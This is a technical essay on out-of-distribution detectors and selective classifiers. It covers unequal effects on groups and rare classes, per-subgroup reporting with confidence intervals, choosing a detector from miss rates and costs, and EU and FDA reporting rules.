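As the threshold rises from zero, the classifier first drops its least confident answers, so a group benefits early only if it has many of them. If the worst group has twice the error rate of the others, it needs at least twice their density of borderline inputs. With a mean margin of 0.5, the small group in the example fails this condition, because its left side is 0.69 and its right side is 0.51. In simulations with mixtures of normal distributions, groups rarely met the condition.

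### Training for equal group accuracy

Since much of the harm comes from low accuracy before any abstention, Jones and colleagues tried to equalize that accuracy across groups. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the classifier to minimize the average loss of the group that currently has the highest. Standard training minimizes the average loss over all inputs, so a small group has little weight.

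The resulting classifiers had much more similar accuracy across groups. When they abstained, the worst group's accuracy improved consistently, at a rate close to that of the reference. Small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training input, and often nobody has recorded the labels or even identified the groups. Groups with equal accuracy can also benefit unequally from abstention, because its effect depends on the whole distribution of margins. For example, if one group's margins are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another's with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, both groups have 84.1% accuracy without abstention. At a threshold of 1, the first group's accuracy rises to 95.6% with 52% coverage, and the second's rises to 91.2% with 76% coverage. In the experiments, group DRO also made the margin distributions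 similar, although it does not aim to.

Jones and colleagues do not settle how to weigh the downsides of abstention or unequal coverage. That question matters more for a detector based on internal features, which may let fewer confident mistakes through but can also reject many correct answers from a group whose inputs look unusual.

### Rare classes

An overall acceptance rate of 95% can hide very different rates for individual classes. Suppose a detector rejects 1% of common moths and 41% of one rare known species. If the rare species makes up 10% of the known moths, the overall rejection rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, as intended. If the survey moves to a site where half of the known moths belong to the rare species, the overall rejection rate rises to 21%, even though the detector and threshold have not changed.

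*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that in seven pretrained models with a single threshold, the share of inputs accepted differed greatly between known classes, and the rates varied further when the experimenters changed the mixture of classes. Using a separate threshold for each class kept the acceptance rates much steadier.

However, a separate threshold that accepts 95% of a rare species with low scores has to be low, so it also admits more unknown moths that the classifier mistakes for that species. The threshold is also hard to set when there are few examples. With 20 validation pictures of a species, the 5% mark depends on a single picture.

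Rare classes tend to have low scores because the network has seen too few examples to learn distinctive features for them. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on versions of CIFAR in which the most common class has 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. Their plot of the features of a classifier trained with outlier exposure shows the rare classes, such as horse, ship and truck, overlapping heavily with pictures of unknown classes. A rare class that resembles the training outliers is at particular risk of being rejected, like the known moth on a leaf in the earlier example.

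Their remedy adjusts a network pretrained on a larger collection to the new data. It then links each picture to its most similar neighbours in a graph, and a second network refines each picture's features using those of its neighbours. Compared with the best earlier methods, this lowered the false positive rate by 12.55% on the ten-class version and 8.51% on the hundred-class version. Accuracy on rare classes rose by 10.64% and 12.95%. OOD detection and accuracy on rare classes can therefore improve together, at least when suitable pretraining data exist.

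*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng and Ge, 2025) describes OOD inputs that resemble common classes as well as rare ones, so rarity does not explain every confusion between known and unknown inputs. The method treats common and rare classes separately in training, adjusts the softmax temperature for each class, and chooses training outliers by how closely they resemble either group. It improved both OOD detection and classification.

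### Groups of people

The same mechanism can affect people who are rare in the training data. *FairOD* (2020) raised this concern about outlier detectors that select people for audits in finance, healthcare and security. A detector that flags unusual records may flag members of a minority because there are few of them, even when minority status does not predict fraud or crime. The paper proposes a detector designed to flag each group at the same rate while still ranking the high-risk cases first within each group.

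*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) examined detectors that learn to compress face images and flag the ones they compress badly. African Americans made up less than 15% of one dataset but accounted for many of the outliers. The paper suggests three possible causes: the network uses its limited capacity mostly for features of larger groups, some groups vary more in irrelevant features such as hats, and some group labels are wrong. Wrong labels would mean that part of the measured disparity comes from the labels rather than the detector.

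*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* tested methods that decide whether a set of new retinal images differs from the original set. The methods detected a change more readily when the new patients all came from an ethnic group that was less common in the original data. With 500 images to test, two of the methods detected a shift to only African or only Asian patients every time, after training on as few as 500 examples. According to the paper, such a shift resembles an OOD shift. The results show that the images carry information that a detector could respond to, although the methods judge sets of images and don't reject individual patients.

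Recent work on abstention raises similar concerns. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictive uncertainty concentrates in under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can widen existing gaps. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about small subgroups and notes that researchers usually check fairness only for a few broad groups. It proposes abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out every fixed prediction for a subgroup, so that a group does not lose its predictions merely because it is small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could also use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would prefer not to serve.

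A statistical guarantee on the overall false-alarm rate does not protect any particular group. *When Does Score Fusion Help?*, which concerns camera and laser sensors, makes this point about its own guarantee. A detector can keep false alarms below 5% overall and still flag far more inputs from one group or region. The paper recommends a separate guarantee for each group, using Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent test inputs from each of k groups, and a total error probability of δ, each group's true rate exceeds its measured rate by at most

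√( log(k/δ) / (2n) )

With ten groups and an error probability of 5%, the allowance for sampling error is 1.6 percentage points if each group has 10,000 inputs and 16.3 points if each has 100. So if a group with 100 test inputs has a measured false-alarm rate of 5%, the guarantee is only that its true rate is below about 21%.

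## Reporting by subgroup and choosing a detector for use

A team that deploys a detector runs it at one threshold, on a mix of inputs that may differ from the benchmark's. To compare two detectors, the team needs three things that an average over test sets doesn't provide: each detector's miss rates on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs at that threshold, a rough estimate of how common each kind of input will be, and a judgement of how much harm each kind of miss would do.

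### Misses under different mixtures

Shin and Kim report miss rates at 95% acceptance as well as AUROC. With ResNet-50, the softmax response misses 65.68% of near-OOD inputs and 51.45% of far-OOD inputs. KNN misses 74.24% and 34.25%. Out of 1,000 OOD inputs, the two detectors therefore miss the following numbers:

| Near-OOD share | Softmax response | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 571 | 502 |
| 67% | 610 | 610 |
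| 90% | 643 | 702 |

KNN misses 69 fewer inputs at 40%, the benchmark's share, but about 60 more at 90%, which is plausible for a camera that photographs almost only moths.

The break-even share is 67% here, but it was about 40% when we compared the same two detectors by AUROC. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no operator would use, so the break-even share for a deployed detector should be calculated from miss rates at its planned threshold.

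### The cost of a miss

Misses also differ in cost. Let π be the share of all inputs that are OOD and w the near-OOD share of those. Let m_near and m_far be the miss rates, f the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and c_near, c_far and c_alarm the costs of the three kinds of error. Then

expected cost per input = π · [ w · c_near · m_near + (1 − w) · c_far · m_far ] + (1 − π) · c_alarm · f

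When both detectors accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, f is 5% for each. The last term is then the same for both, provided that every false alarm costs the same, and π doesn't affect which detector is cheaper. KNN's near-OOD miss rate is 8.56 points higher than the softmax response's, and its far-OOD miss rate is 17.20 points lower. If a near-OOD miss costs k times as much as a far-OOD miss, KNN is cheaper when the near-OOD share is below

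w* = 17.20 / (17.20 + 8.56 · k)

| Cost of a near-OOD miss, relative to a far-OOD miss | Break-even near-OOD share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 17% |

In a moth survey, a missed leaf adds a false record that an entomologist may notice later, while a missed moth may be an undescribed species that nobody looks at again. If missing a moth is more than three times as bad as missing a leaf, KNN has no advantage even at the benchmark's own mixture. Galil and colleagues similarly argue that a median difficulty level may matter most for an entertainment product, and the hardest level for a medical one.

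Before estimating how much each kind of miss matters, a team can drop any detector that another one beats on every group. With ResNet-50, ASH misses 63.33% of near-OOD and 19.52% of far-OOD inputs, the lowest rates of the study's 18 detectors when used without PLUS, so the team can drop KNN and the softmax response. With ViT-B/16, however, ASH misses more than 94% of each group.

With a third classifier, Swin-T, no single detector has the lowest miss rate on both groups. GEN, an output-based score related to entropy, is best on near-OOD inputs, and ViM is best on far-OOD inputs:

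| Detector on Swin-T | Near-OOD misses | Far-OOD misses | Fewest misses of the 18 when the near-OOD share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 74.67% | 24.52% | below 8% |
| MDS++ | 67.66% | 25.17% | 8% to 65% |
| GEN | 63.62% | 32.59% | above 65% |

### When nobody knows the mixture

Nobody knows the future mixture of OOD inputs, and Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that a true distribution of them always meaningfully exists. But choosing a detector from the Swin-T comparison requires only a rough estimate of the share that will be near-OOD. An operator who expects that share to be somewhere between 10% and 60% can choose MDS++, if missing a near-OOD input is as bad as missing a far-OOD one.

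An operator who doesn't know what share of OOD inputs will be near-OOD can compare how far each detector could fall behind the best choice. MDS++ is never more than 4.0 points worse than the best of the 18 detectors at any share, while GEN can be 8.1 points worse and ViM 11.1. MDS++ is therefore the cautious choice, though it would be the wrong one for a team that cares mainly about near-OOD inputs.

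As with AUROC, these ranges hold only if the inputs within each group resemble those in the benchmark.

### What a subgroup report should contain

Most of the figures a team needs fit in one table. The example below uses invented numbers for a moth survey team that is considering a new detector. Each detector's threshold rejects 5% of known moths overall.

| Group | Test pictures | Assumed share | Current detector | New detector | Change in points (95% interval) |
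|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OOD pictures missed* | | | | | |
| Unknown species, known genus | 400 | 30% | 62% | 69% | +7 (+3 to +11) |
| Unknown genus, known family | 900 | 30% | 55% | 54% | −1 (−3 to +1) |
| Unknown family | 600 | 15% | 41% | 30% | −11 (−14 to −8) |
| Not a moth | 1,500 | 25% | 38% | 12% | −26 (−28 to −24) |
| *Known moths wrongly flagged* | | | | | |
| Common species | 5,000 | 80% | 4% | 2% | −2 (−2.5 to −1.5) |
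| Rare species | 300 | 20% | 9% | 17% | +8 (+4 to +12) |

With the assumed shares, the overall miss rate falls from 51% to 44%. But the new detector misses more of the unknown species from known genera, which were already the worst group, and it wrongly flags almost twice as many rare known moths. If a miss in the worst group is more than about four times as harmful as any other miss, the survey should keep its current detector, even ignoring the extra false alarms.

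The team should calculate all figures at the threshold it will use in practice, and set that threshold on known pictures that are not in the test set. A team that plans to accept 99% of known inputs cannot rely on results measured at 95%. If the report also states each subgroup's assumed share of the inputs, other survey teams can substitute their own shares and recalculate the totals.

The report should also name the data the developers used to train the detector or choose its settings. If they tuned the new detector on pictures of leaves, it will probably do worse on other objects than the 12% in the "not a moth" row suggests. The report should identify the exact classifier as well, since a detector's advantage can disappear when the classifier is retrained.

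Each group must contain the same pictures for both detectors, so the last column needs fixed groups, such as those based on taxonomy. The ImageNet severity levels are unsuitable because they differ from score to score.

### Results for individual classes

Each row of such a table is also an average. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured miss rates separately for the 64 classes in NINCO. The detector with the lowest mean miss rate, the Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts. The classifier often took the seals for sea lions, and the detector accepted them more often than it accepted pictures of known classes. The seals can be recognized, since a transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, which has a fur seal class, named them correctly 92% of the time.

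The class results also show which classes account for an average gain. On one vision transformer, the maximum logit had a lower mean miss rate than the softmax response, but the gain came mainly from the easier classes, and it did no better on the hardest ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole distribution of class results, along with the figure for each class. They consider an improvement on most classes much stronger evidence than an improvement in the mean.

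They report results on simple synthetic pictures separately from the main result, as the number of tests a detector fails. A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the pictures. A 20% miss rate on single-colour pictures would be alarming, but it would barely change a mean over many classes. With one ConvNeXt classifier, ViM accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey picture. A moth survey using that combination would record a moth whenever a failed camera sent a black frame.

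### How precise the figures are

A miss rate m, measured on n independent pictures, has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 · √( m · (1 − m) / n )

Galil and colleagues use 1,000 classes per severity level and 50 test pictures per class. For a miss rate of 60%, the margin of error is 13.6 percentage points for a single class and 0.4 points for a whole severity level of 50,000 pictures.

The formula is unreliable for small groups with very low or very high rates. If a detector misses none of 50 pictures, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval gives a range of 0% to 7.1%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals to compare a chest X-ray classifier's results across groups of patients.

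The 0.4-point margin applies to new pictures of the same 1,000 classes. An operator usually wants to know how the detector will do on other classes, and the margin for that depends more on the number of classes than on the number of pictures. If miss rates vary between classes with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin is about 1.5 points with 1,000 classes and 6 points with NINCO's 64, and more pictures of the same 64 classes would hardly reduce the 6-point margin.

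Comparing two detectors on the same pictures is more precise than the separate margins suggest, because pictures that both detectors miss, or both catch, cancel out. Let b be the number of pictures that only the new detector misses, and c the number that only the old one misses. The change in the miss rate is (b − c)/n, and its margin of error is

1.96 · √( ( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / n )

In the first row of the moth table, b is 44, c is 16 and n is 400. The change is 7 points, with a margin of 3.7. If we treated the two miss rates as coming from separate sets of pictures, the margin would be 6.6.

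### Many groups, many chances of a false alarm

The more groups a team tests, the more likely it is to find a difference by luck. If two detectors are equally good at all eleven severity levels, and the levels are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. With 64 classes, the chance is 96%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons, which makes each interval about 45% wider for eleven levels and 71% wider for 64 classes. Bissoto and colleagues used it to test whether a group's results differed from those of all other patients. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, to identify the recorded traits typical of each group. It is less strict, so it suits a first search for groups that need a closer look. In the moth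 table, both losses remain after a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons.

Corrections of this kind protect against reporting a loss that isn't real. A team replacing a working detector has more reason to worry about missing a real one, and a wide interval that includes zero does not rule out a loss. The team can decide in advance how large a loss it would tolerate and adopt the new detector only if the intervals for all important groups stay below that limit. With a limit of two points, the "unknown genus" row passes, since its interval ends at +1, and the "known genus" row fails.

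Picking the worst group introduces another bias, which makes its miss rate look too high. If all 64 classes had a true miss rate of 60% and 50 test pictures each, the highest measured rate would still average about 76%. Choosing the worst group on half of the pictures and measuring its miss rate on the other half removes this bias.

### Groups that nobody has recorded

A team can report only the groups that it knows about. Bissoto and colleagues tested whether an algorithm can find others. They trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient records. They then searched for groups as follows:

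1. Compute features for each X-ray with CLIP, which was not trained for medical images.
2. Combine these features with the classifier's own predictions.
3. Sort the validation images into 15 clusters with a statistical mixture model, without using the correct diagnoses.
4. Assign each of the 22,281 test images to a cluster, and measure the classifier's performance in each one.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age and race. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier found, ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the groups based on recorded attributes.

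Part of this contrast arises because the clustering uses the classifier's predictions, so it can gather the images that the classifier called positive into one group. In the group with 61% accuracy, the classifier detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but labeled only 2% of the healthy ones negative, so it was calling almost every image positive. The two next-worst groups, with accuracies of 76% and 77%, also had a higher share of positive predictions than the rest of the images. Without these three groups, accuracy ranges from 83% to 92%, which is narrower than the range for the recorded groups.

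The method was still useful, because the group with 76% accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, which the records didn't list. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier with group DRO, using membership in this cluster as the group label. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only about 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance. In a separate check, they added two artificial marks to the X-rays, and the algorithm found every combination of them without any information about either.

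Some discovered groups had no clear explanation. Two of them looked similar in the records, but the classifier's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. The groups found also depended on the features used. Features from a version of CLIP trained on biomedical data produced four groups linked to lung disease, while those from the ordinary version produced none.

The study concerns a classifier's accuracy, but a team could use the same approach to compare two OOD detectors. The team should cluster the pictures without using either detector's scores or the classifier's predictions, so that the groups don't depend on what is being tested. As in the study, it should form the clusters on one set of pictures and measure results on another. Clusters of OOD pictures would show which kinds of unknown input a new detector misses more often, and clusters of known pictures would show which kinds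 of known input it has started to reject.

### Saving on labels

Subgroup results require labelled pictures, and an entomologist's time is expensive. To choose between two detectors, the team needs labels only for the pictures on which the detectors disagree. In the invented survey, that is 963 of 8,700 pictures, or 11%. Those labels are enough to count the extra misses and false alarms each detector makes in each group, and so to choose between the detectors. Estimating the miss rates would also require labels for a random sample of the other pictures.

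This also works on live inputs, which come in the mixture the operator faces. A survey could run both detectors for a month and have an entomologist label the inputs on which they disagree. If OOD inputs are rare, most of the disagreements will be about known moths, and it will take longer to compare the detectors on unknown ones.

Using subgroup results from another site would take even less work, but those results may not hold at the new site. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray classifiers on images from Boston and tested them on collections from other places. Classifiers that performed better overall in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but the gaps between patient groups were much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, classifiers with smaller gaps in Boston tended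 to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak.

Small groups give noisy figures. If a detector misses 12 of 20 pictures, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from 39% to 78%. That is too wide to compare two good detectors, but it rules out a miss rate of 10%. Leaving the group out of the report would hide both the high miss rate and the uncertainty about it. The team can collect more pictures of the group, merge it with a similar one, or send all its inputs to a person until better figures are available.

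### Why a detector cannot simply switch by level

If one detector is better on near-OOD inputs and another on far-OOD inputs, a deployed system can't simply use each where it does best, because live inputs don't come with difficulty labels. For example, it isn't clear whether an unknown moth shares a genus with a known one until somebody has identified it.

The detector score does not solve this problem, because an input with a high score may be a very hard OOD input or an ordinary known one, and the detector fails to tell these apart.

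Two detectors can still work together on every input. For example, the system could flag a picture if either detector flags it. If each accepts 97.5% of known pictures, the pair rejects at most 5% of them. But each detector then has a lower threshold than it would have alone, so the pair may miss more OOD inputs than the better detector would by itself, and only testing the pair can show whether it does. The system could also add the detectors' scores, as PLUS does, though Shin and Kim leave a weight that adapts to each input for future work.

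Switching is possible for groups that the system can recognize in advance, such as camera sites, types of equipment or recorded patient traits. Bissoto and colleagues found that the classifier detected only 10% of enlarged hearts in a group of mostly men with a high body mass index. They suggest sending such patients to a specialist instead of relying on the classifier. A hospital can do that because it knows a patient's sex and weight before the X-ray.

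### What rules and guidance ask for

Current rules are much clearer about requiring results for groups of people than results by difficulty. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page with the amendments of July 2026, requires the instructions for use of a high-risk AI system to state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used.

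The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the accuracy for specific groups of people, the main characteristics of the test data, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate. The Commission's *Article 15* page adds a general duty to declare accuracy levels. Neither these provisions nor Article 13 mentions input difficulty or requires separate results for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. However, Article 13 does require providers to disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, so a provider that knows its detector fails on near-OOD inputs would arguably have to disclose that.

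The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the EU AI Act to make some subgroup tests easier to carry out. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would suffice. Companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, may do the same but need not run such tests. Smaller companies may also submit simplified documentation.

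The amendment could also narrow the reporting duties. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission can limit requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 15, where other EU law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

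In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detailed recommendations for medical devices in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft. The reporting it recommends for device labelling is similar to the moth table. FDA asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates and for results across important subgroups, including those defined by patient characteristics, geographic site and the equipment that collected the data. If a device can run at several thresholds, the labelling should describe its performance at each, with subgroup results where applicable.

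FDA's list of patient characteristics includes disease severity, which is related to difficulty but not the same. An early tumour may be harder to detect than an advanced one, but both can belong to classes the device was trained on. The labelling advice does not cover how well a device flags conditions it was never trained to recognize, or how this varies with their resemblance to known conditions.

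FDA also suggests including a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations. Miss rates by difficulty level would fit in the card's performance section. The guidance may change soon. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

Even reporting by recorded groups is still rare. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age group.
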